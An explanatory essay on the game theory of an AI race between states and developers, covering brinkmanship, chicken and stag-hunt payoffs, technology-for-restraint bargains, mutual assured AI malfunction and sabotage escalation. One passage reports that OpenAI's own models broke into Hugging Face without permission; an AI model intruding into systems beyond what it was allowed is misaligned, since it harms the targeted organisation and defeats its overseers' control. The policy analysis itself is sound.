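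To other parties, a party with a high critical risk looks the same as one with a low estimate of the danger. A party with a critical risk of 40 percent that thinks the danger is half its true size will keep going until the true risk reaches 80 percent. So will a party that estimates the danger correctly and has a critical risk of 80 percent. If both learned that the true risk was already 60 percent, the first would stop and the second would continue. A party that wants to look resolved therefore has little to gain from an agreed measurement of the danger, because agreement might reveal that it had only underestimated the danger.

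### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both sides know whose critical risk is higher, Powell concludes that the less resolved side gives way immediately, since it would have to give way eventually and can avoid running any risk by doing so at once. It doesn't need to know the exact limits, only which is higher. A risk-tolerant party that could prove its limit was higher would therefore get its concession without creating any danger.

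Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolved one. Powell compares them to an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money, and both run the risk set by the lower bid. If one side will hold out until the risk of disaster reaches 8 percent and the other until it reaches 5 percent, the first side wins, but both have run a 5 percent risk.

States usually run far less risk than the most they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. A state's critical risk is the most it would run if doing so were certain to make its rival yield. In a real crisis, holding out a little longer only makes the rival somewhat more likely to yield. So even a correct estimate that a government's critical risk is 40 percent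 doesn't show that it would keep racing at a 40 percent risk.

A state can practice brinkmanship without being reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it. They accepted some risk of it and used that risk to limit Soviet options. In Powell's reading, they were very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down.

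In Powell's 2003 model, a less resolved state can outlast a more resolved one if it has a reputation for toughness. A state holds out longer if it is more resolved or if its rival thinks it is tough, and it gives up sooner if it thinks its rival is tough.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves. In the model, greater resolve can lower a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff, and less misperception can make a crisis less stable. There have been too few nuclear crises to test these theoretical results properly, but they are a good reason not to assume that the party willing to run the most risk wins the most concessions.

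### Warnings and threats in an AI race

Whether "We will race regardless" is a warning or a threat depends on what the party would want to do if its rival didn't give way. The table below gives three invented cases with two equally capable parties. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
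|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a rival's safe win | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster if one party races | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of disaster if both race | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Payoff if the party races and its rival stops | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Payoff if both stop | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Payoff if both race | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Payoff if the party stops and its rival races | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

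In the prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by racing, whatever the rival does. It gets 0.90 instead of 0.70 if the rival stops, and 0.54 instead of 0.18 if the rival races. The rival should therefore believe the party's warning that it "will race regardless". But being believed doesn't help the party, because the rival's best reply is to race too. The rival also has no reason to offer a concession unless something would make the party stop after receiving it.

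Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In this version of the AI race, two hurried programs are much more dangerous than one. A party still does better to race if the rival stops (0.90 against 0.70), but it does better to stop if the rival races (0.54 against 0.40). "We will race regardless" is now a threat, because the party would rather not carry it out if the rival races. If the rival believes the threat, it stops and the party gets 0.90. But the rival has good reason to doubt it, so the party needs some way to commit itself to racing.

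In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In an AI race with this structure, a party does better by racing only if its rival races. If a party convinces its rival that it will race regardless, the rival will race too, and each will get a payoff of 0.36 instead of the 0.70 each would get if neither raced.

A party gains from a credible threat to keep racing only if its rival would rather lose than race too. With the chicken payoffs, where losing to a safe winner is worth 0.6 to the rival, the rival gives way if the chance of disaster when both race is above 32.5 percent. If losing to a safe winner were worth only 0.2, that chance would have to be above 70 percent. Threats to keep racing should therefore work better on a rival that mildly dislikes losing than on one that strongly fears it.

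### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as an argument for racing. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has also disputed the comparison in several posts over the years. Supporters and critics of the comparison disagree partly about what a party would do if it knew its rival would stop.

Let C be a party's payoff if both stop, and p the chance that a system built by one party alone causes a disaster. Racing alone is better than stopping together only if

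p < (W − C)/(W − D).

This is the formula for critical risk with C in place of Y. In the table, the threshold is 30 percent, so a party would race alone at a risk of 10 percent but not at 40 percent. The threshold falls as disaster gets worse. It is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as far below C as victory is above it, and 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as far below.

The payoff from losing doesn't appear in the formula, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a party fears that outcome, the more confident it must be that its rival will stop in order to justify stopping itself. With the stag hunt payoffs, it must be at least 71 percent sure. If losing to a safe winner were worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, 55 percent would be enough. A way to check that the rival has stopped could therefore prevent a race.

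Supporters of the prisoner's dilemma view can reply that a pause also has drawbacks, such as delayed medical discoveries. If C were 0.4, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 60 percent. A leader may also value victory more than the country does, for example because he hopes advanced AI will save him from dying of old age. And some developers consider the danger so low that they would race alone even if C were close to W.

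Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes a particular level of danger from AI. Two rivals who estimate that danger differently may be playing different games. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent may race whatever its rival does, while a rival that puts it at 40 percent would stop if it were sure the other side would stop too.

### How an AI race differs from a nuclear crisis

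Powell gives two conditions for brinkmanship: both sides must consider some outcome worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. He thinks both hold when the United States confronts a small nuclear state. In an AI race, the sides may not agree that such an outcome is possible. A government could sincerely believe that loss of control over AI is science fiction, whereas nobody doubts that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city.

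A rival's carelessness puts pressure on a government only if that government takes the danger seriously. A careless party therefore has some leverage over a cautious one that the cautious one lacks in return. The careless party may not realize it has this leverage, since it doesn't think it is endangering anyone.

The danger is also harder to see in an AI race than it was in the Cold War. Schelling points out that a government can't raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready to go to war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can control the situation, such as sending troops toward Berlin during the Cold War. A developer that cancels its safety tests does so in private, and outsiders who hear about it may disagree about whether the tests mattered.

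Powell cites work by the economist Barry Nalebuff showing that when a brinkmanship crisis becomes dangerous faster, states give up sooner, so they run the same risk as before. But they can do that only if they know how fast the danger is rising. Two AI developers who don't know could both pass their critical risks without noticing.

A threat to keep racing may have no clear demand or stopping point attached. In 1962 the United States wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and it could watch them leave. A demand to slow AI development does not settle how much to slow, for how long or who would check. An agreement could also take a long time to reach. If the race carried a 0.5 percent risk of disaster each week and the sides needed 40 weeks to negotiate and put checks in place, the cumulative risk would be about 18 percent before the demand could take effect.

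Schelling's box stops when the opponent complies, but a party that wants its rival out of the race usually means to finish building the system itself, so some of the danger remains after the rival yields. Suppose yielding to a safe winner is worth 0.6. If the winner's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, yielding is worth 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the rival's critical risk rises from 40 to 52 percent.

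A reckless party can therefore undermine its own threat. With the chicken payoffs, the rival gives way because it gets 0.54 by stopping and 0.40 by racing. If the threatener's system had a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster on its own, instead of 10 percent, stopping would be worth only 0.36 to the rival, so it would race. To win the concession, the threatener has to convince the rival that a two-sided race would be terrible but that the threatener's own victory would be fairly safe, which is hard for a party that wants to be known for taking few precautions.

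Racing improves a developer's position as well as creating danger, while the standard models of brinkmanship treat the danger only as a source of pressure. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off between military power and risk. In that model, a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. A developer facing a more determined rival might similarly hold back some of its effort. But a developer has commercial reasons to work fast even when it isn't bargaining with anyone, so its rival may not recognize speed as a threat.

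### Ways to be believed, and what they cost

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. (Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.)

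Even a fairly small forfeit can make the threat credible. With the chicken payoffs, a party whose rival races gets 0.54 by stopping and 0.40 by racing, so it would rather stop. If it arranges to forfeit 0.15 if it stops, stopping is worth only 0.39, and it will race. A rival that sees this does better to stop. The commitment works only if the rival sees it before making one of its own. If both have made the same arrangement, both race and each gets 0.40, although both could have had 0.70.

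Investment in data centers is a weak commitment to keep racing. The owner can't get the money back, but the chips can serve customers or run other research while a dangerous project waits. A company that had borrowed heavily against future revenue from one model would be more firmly committed, but it would also be in trouble if the model turned out to be unsafe to sell.

A legislature could pass a law forbidding its government from slowing AI development. A rival might take this commitment seriously because repealing the law would take time and embarrass its supporters. If the legislature could repeal it in a week, the rival would have little reason to believe the commitment. But a law that is hard to repeal might also prevent the government from accepting a good agreement or responding to new evidence that the technology was dangerous.

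Delegation means giving the decision to someone who would want to race. A government might hand control of its program to an official who considers defeat intolerable, or say that its companies will race and that it has no power to stop them. That claim may be believable, but the government then can't promise that the companies will stop if the rival concedes.

A party can also make its threat credible by building a reputation for refusing to slow down. This takes time and exposes the party to the danger each time it refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble doing this now, since both paused some of their work in 2026.

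### Reputations for recklessness

Ellsberg's last method is the one politicians know best. In October 1969, President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to convince Soviet leaders that he might do something extreme over Vietnam. The Soviets did not push North Vietnam to accept his terms.

The wider evidence is mostly discouraging too. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus tested statistically whether leaders with a reputation for madness did better at coercion. She found that the reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. In crises, it sometimes hurt leaders but could help under certain conditions. Reputations aren't assigned at random, so part of the result may come from the kinds of countries these leaders run and the disputes they are involved in.

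McManus's earlier article, *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), helps explain when a reputation for madness might work. She compared Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, and argued that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about one issue. An opponent can believe that such a leader will fight over that issue and still expect him to keep a bargain. Opponents may fear a leader who seems unpredictable about everything, but they can't expect him to keep his word.

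*The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) argues that attempts to look mad usually fail for one of three reasons. The target misses the message, notices it but doesn't believe it, or believes it but still refuses to give in because it doubts that a madman would leave it alone afterward.

The last problem seems especially serious for AI. A rival that gave up its program might be unable to restart it in time if the winner broke a promise. It would also have to trust a party with a reputation for recklessness to build the most powerful technology in the world. If McManus is right, a government that is careful about most things but known to consider second place in AI intolerable would be more persuasive than one that seems careless about everything. This conclusion extrapolates from disputes about territory and weapons.

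### Trading technology for restraint

A laggard can sometimes win a concession without pretending to be reckless, because racing would be in its interest. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

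Two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, each state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown level of knowledge, a discovery produces transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Until then, every advance brings ordinary benefits, which are larger for a state that has knowledge its rival lacks.

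Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, the bargain ends for good and each state goes back to acting in its own interest.

The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

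The laggard's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its side of a deal. Sharing technology preserves that ability because it keeps the laggard close enough to restart a serious race. If the leader paid in money instead, the gap would grow with each discovery until the laggard was too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that saw this coming would restart its research shortly before that point, and a leader that expected the restart would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the two may never reach an agreement. A single large payment at the start would let the laggard take the money and keep racing.

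Both sides must still prefer the bargain to a race, and a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept it but the leader less willing. A laggard close behind may refuse because it has a good chance of winning. A laggard far behind will accept, but the leader may see little reason to give anything to a state that is unlikely to catch up. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard refuses if it is one discovery behind, both accept if it is two behind, and the leader refuses if it is three or more behind.

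In that example, a state that loses is four units worse off per period. If it were only one unit worse off, the laggard would accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it would no longer care enough about preventing a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible.

A bargain doesn't always require a middle-sized gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share technology even with a very distant laggard, just to stop it from experimenting. The shared danger from the laggard's research then wins it some of the leader's technology, but the leader still finishes first. When ordinary advances are valuable enough, no bargain works at any gap.

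Some bargains can last even if one side can cheat in secret. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do hidden research while it continues to receive the leader's technology. It may still choose not to cheat if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule instead. That bargain can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing for a while from one that is hiding its results.

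Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty that only restricted the spread of weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, objected that it would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The superpowers then added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

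The treaty is imperfect evidence for the bargain. American security guarantees also kept some allies from building nuclear weapons, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons program more likely. Stafford and Trager acknowledge both points, as well as Swango's (2014) objection that the United States never committed itself to such a trade when it ratified the treaty. They answer that the promise of assistance was still essential to winning over the countries that would have to give up the bomb.

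Separating the technology the leader shares from the technology the laggard gives up would be harder with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can check whether a country is enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs, but a better method for training a coding assistant may also be a step toward transformative AI. The leader can also offer only what the laggard can't already learn from published research and released models. The laggard must also be able to stop, so it can't take the deal if it has passed a law against slowing down or handed its program to people who will never accept second place.

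## Escalation control: how sabotage or attack can cancel a lead

A laggard that can't catch up and can't get a deal may still be able to damage the leader's program. If the laggard will risk a war to do so, the leader may gain nothing from being willing to risk accidents. In an earlier example, skipping precautions gained a developer 0.8 months on average, after allowing for setbacks. If its haste also adds a 10 percent chance that a rival state sabotages the program and sets it back a year, that gain becomes an average loss of 0.4 months. Skipping precautions loses time on average once the added chance of sabotage passes about 7 percent.

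### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already live under the threat that a rival will cancel an AI lead by sabotage or attack. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker.

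The trigger for sabotage or attack is a bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning AI so far ahead of everyone else's that its owner could dominate all other states, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. One route is to have AI systems do all AI research. If that made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

A rival has two reasons to attack such a project. The developer might lose control of its AI, which would endanger the rival along with everyone else, or it might keep control and be able to dominate the rival. Precautions address only the first reason, so even a careful leader can provoke an attack, but a reckless leader gives its rival both reasons.

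The attacks Hendrycks and colleagues describe form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for an ordinary malfunction, to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A state has little reason to start an AI project if it expects a rival to wreck it before completion. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's project in advance, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten punishment after an attack. Each side can stop the other's project, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence and gives governments time to agree on inspections.

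They think this situation exists by default, without a treaty, but must be maintained. They recommend that each government state which actions it would respond to and how, build its data centers away from cities, and let rivals check that apparently ordinary AI services are nothing more. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

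As evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and both the Soviet Union and China got the bomb. This suggests that states consider such attacks more readily than they carry them out.

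RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also predicts sabotage. In its game-theory model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but both choose sabotage if the game is played only once. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack keeps the peace.

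### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple calculation shows what a state has to believe before it attacks. Let x be the chance that the rival's project, if left alone, leads to the state being dominated or destroyed. Let a be the chance that an attack stops the project, and w the chance that the attack starts a major war. Suppose the state assigns a value of 0 to domination, destruction and major war, and 1 to any other outcome.

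Waiting is then worth 1 − x. An attack that doesn't start a war cuts the danger from x to (1 − a)x, so attacking is worth (1 − w)(1 − x + ax). The state does better to attack if

w < ax/(1 − x + ax).

This is the state's critical risk, where the disaster is war. The table shows how it changes with how much the state fears the project and how good its weapons are.

| Danger if the project continues (x) | Highest acceptable chance of war if attacks work 30% of the time | Highest acceptable chance of war if attacks work 80% of the time |
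|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 23% | 44% |
| 90% | 73% | 88% |

A terrified state would attack even with poor weapons and a high risk of war, but a state that sees little danger would attack only if it thought war was very unlikely, even if its weapons were good.

Fear of superintelligence is therefore a large part of the dispute. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely. They think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly.

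That fear doesn't have to be accurate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) brings together several experts who disagree about how dangerous the race is. One of them, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

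### Seeing the rival's progress

A state must notice a dangerous project before it can carry out the MAIM threat. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage against AI companies is fairly easy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centers, a lot of electricity, a supply chain and many researchers. They acknowledge that hiding one could become easier if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

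In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made earlier with two colleagues at the research organization RAND, that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's point. A satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the models inside are answering customers' questions or designing new models.

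Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one in 20 large projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spying. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival was complying, without revealing secrets. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI.

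### A recognizable threshold

Mazarr also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and at different times in different fields. A government that attacked after the 400th step would have trouble explaining why it hadn't attacked after the 399th.

The start of fully automated AI research might serve as a threshold, but outsiders would struggle to identify it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a similar test, which is whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A company with full access to its own records would find that hard to judge, and a foreign intelligence service would find it much harder.

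Mazarr and his colleagues warn that without a clear threshold, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack because it misread something. Sarah Kreps also thinks the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives is the most dangerous. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument also requires the race to stay open, but a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress.

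Gradual progress also weakens the case for attacking. If no single step gives the leader overwhelming power, the laggard can wait, catch up or adapt. Mazarr says neither government currently seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

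MAIM therefore has a timing problem. Slow progress gives the laggard plenty of warning but little need to attack, while sudden progress may create an urgent need to attack that the laggard discovers too late.

### Disabling the targets

Mazarr thinks the threat also fails on practical grounds, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, because hackers could sabotage a project without destroying any buildings. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

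The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Such a project might concentrate its chips and researchers in a single compound, which a rival could watch and attack. A commercial industry spread over many companies and sites would be much harder to stop. Katzke and Futerman point out that the strict security needed to keep a project's secrets would also tend to concentrate it, making it more exposed to a single attack.

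Putting data centers underground would offer some protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building this way would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. The delay, expense and risk of sabotage might well deter a company, but a government that believed its survival was at stake could decide to accept them.

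Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, which is nearly the opposite of the agreement Hendrycks and colleagues want. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM rests on a constant threat to attack first. If AI facilities could survive an attack, rivals would have much less reason to launch one. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, protecting the facilities this way would also remove the main restraint on a state that wanted to dominate the others.

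### Making the damage last

An attack cancels a lead only if it delays the leader by longer than the lead. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, it is still three months ahead and will probably guard its systems better. Copies of its models may survive elsewhere, and its researchers still know what they have learned. Destroying large numbers of scarce chips would cause a longer delay, but it would look much more like an act of war.

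The attacker might therefore have to repeat milder attacks. If it sabotaged the leader every four months for two years, and each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a serious conflict, the total chance would be about 26 percent. A government that accepted the first attack because 5 percent seemed tolerable might not have agreed to the whole campaign.

Covert sabotage also deters less than open sabotage, because a victim that doesn't detect it will blame its own engineers and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A government could announce that it is ready to sabotage dangerous projects in general without admitting to any particular operation. But its rival would then suspect sabotage every time a large training run failed, including the runs that fail for ordinary reasons.

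Mazarr also argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could use it to block the attack, so the prospect of sabotage might encourage a final sprint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attack to come well before completion, perhaps during construction. An attack that early would avoid the sprint, but the attacker would have to act when the evidence of danger was weakest.

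### Who has the advantage at each rung?

Neither the leader nor the laggard in an AI race seems likely to have escalation dominance. The table gives a rough judgment for each rung, based on what each side has to lose.

| Rung | Side with the advantage | How the conflict could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually the laggard, because it has more to learn | The leader retaliates for a theft that closed the gap |
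| Covert sabotage | The laggard, unless the leader's AI has made it much better at hacking | The victim blames the wrong country, or blames a rival for an accident |
| Open cyberattack | The side that depends less on the damaged systems | The attack cuts off power or services that civilians need |
| Physical attack on data centers | The side with more dispersed computing | People die, and the victim's public demands retaliation |
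| Broader hostilities | Neither, if both can still retaliate with nuclear weapons | Either side fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces |

At lower levels of escalation, the laggard can often do more harm than it suffers, because the leader has a more valuable program to damage. The leader's main counter is to threaten to escalate further, which it might not want to do.

The highest level of escalation is nuclear war. James Fearon argues in a paper for Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI wouldn't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming first strike or a perfect missile defense would be extremely complex, and nobody could test either under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them in other ways. If he is right, a state with a much weaker AI program can still deter an invasion, so it has less to fear from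 losing the race and less reason to attack the winner.

### Losing control of a limited attack

A state might attack because it expects to keep the fighting small. In the reasoning Katzke and Futerman describe, letting a rival build superintelligence and fighting an all-out nuclear war both look fatal. A limited attack on the rival's data centers might set the project back without provoking nuclear retaliation, because the rival doesn't want a nuclear war either. Having a non-nuclear option could therefore make an attack more likely.

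The victim may not see the attack as limited. If it discovers an intrusion into a government data center, it may be unable to tell whether the attacker wants to slow AI research or to disable military systems before a war. The attacker plans to stop after one strike, but the victim has at most the attacker's word for that.

It may also be unclear who attacked, or whether anyone did. Mueller warns that covert attacks undermine threats of retaliation, since a state can't punish an attacker it hasn't identified. AI systems that act without permission make identifying the attacker even harder. Even OpenAI didn't realize at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese government laboratory instead, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected American intelligence, and an American explanation that the software had acted on its own would have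 sounded like an excuse.

Covert attacks can also make both sides overconfident. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation thinking it can win because it doesn't know that a rival has already compromised its systems. The rival knows about the damage, so it also thinks it can win. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already a possible cause of war. An AI race would raise the stakes of any crisis there.

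Katzke and Futerman cite some evidence for these fears from a war game simulating an AI race, in which the parties that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so the result is better evidence of how people reason about such a race than of how often governments would fight.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a rival will see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and may attack it.

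They find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realize what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- It keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely for such a large project.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, and so have no need to attack. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

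Spying creates another dilemma for the leader. Rivals who can steal its work can keep up easily, so the leader gains little from racing, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

The assumptions also imply a high risk of losing control. A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden leap in capability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to keep up or intervene. After such a leap, researchers would have little time to learn how to control the new system, and an AI strong enough to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. Even if the owner stayed in control, a few people would hold enough power to override a democracy's checks and balances.

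Racing can still be rational. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would go ahead. But the example leaves out war. If the American project also had more than an 11 percent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer.

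Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text makes the intended values clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 4, that threshold would be 33 percent.

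They infer that even very imperfect inspections could prevent a race. In another paper for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI, because military and civilian uses look alike and are closely mixed. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its size.

The argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. A government that wants a better economy or somewhat better weapons doesn't need to believe in a decisive advantage, and its rival has much less reason to go to war over such a program. The argument also doesn't apply to a leader who thinks the rival would never dare to attack.

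### Promising restraint

Mueller divides a leader's ways of preventing an attack into three groups: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), by Patell of GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a strategy of the third kind. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The aim is American security, since a war with a major power would be extremely harmful to the United States even if it won.

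A promise like this has to hold even if the United States becomes so powerful that today's penalties no longer matter. It also has to hold if the country's intentions change, which might happen because new leaders take office and because great power may change the people who hold it.

Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help much. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a restrained leader and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate everyone later. Either would pay 10 to reassure its rivals, so the rivals can't tell from the payment which kind of leader they face.

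A deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks its promise works better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But an aggressive leader will give up any deposit that is worth less to it than domination. It might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at once.

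In the near term, the United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more say over first strikes, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Patell and Guest don't think any of these would be enough alone, but several together might be. They also warn that some could backfire. For example, public rules for weapons designed by AI might make rivals think such weapons were about to appear.

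The promise is easier to make if rivals are unsure that they are in danger. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The danger is 12.5 percent, and it falls to 5 percent if restraint measures reduce the chance of use to 20 percent. If the rival's attacks would work 80 percent of the time, the highest chance of war it would accept falls from about 10 percent to 4 percent. The promise can therefore help even if the rival only partly believes it.

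In a 2025 reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust.

Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to each pledge not to attack the other's AI program. He admits that they trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. His plan, Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for infrastructure and society against AI-related disasters. It would probably work best if AI progress is as gradual as he expects.

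Promising restraint addresses the rival's fear of being dominated, but not its fear that the leader will lose control of its system. An American pledge not to dominate China wouldn't protect China from an American system that escaped everyone's control. In the table, the leader's precautions reduce the chance of losing control from 30 to 5 percent. Its promise of restraint reduces the chance that it dominates the rival, if it keeps control, from 50 to 10 percent. An attack would stop the project 80 percent of the time.

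| What the leader does | Danger to the rival | Highest chance of war the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 60% |
| Takes precautions only | 52.5% | 47% |
| Promises restraint only | 37% | 32% |
| Both | 14.5% | 12% |

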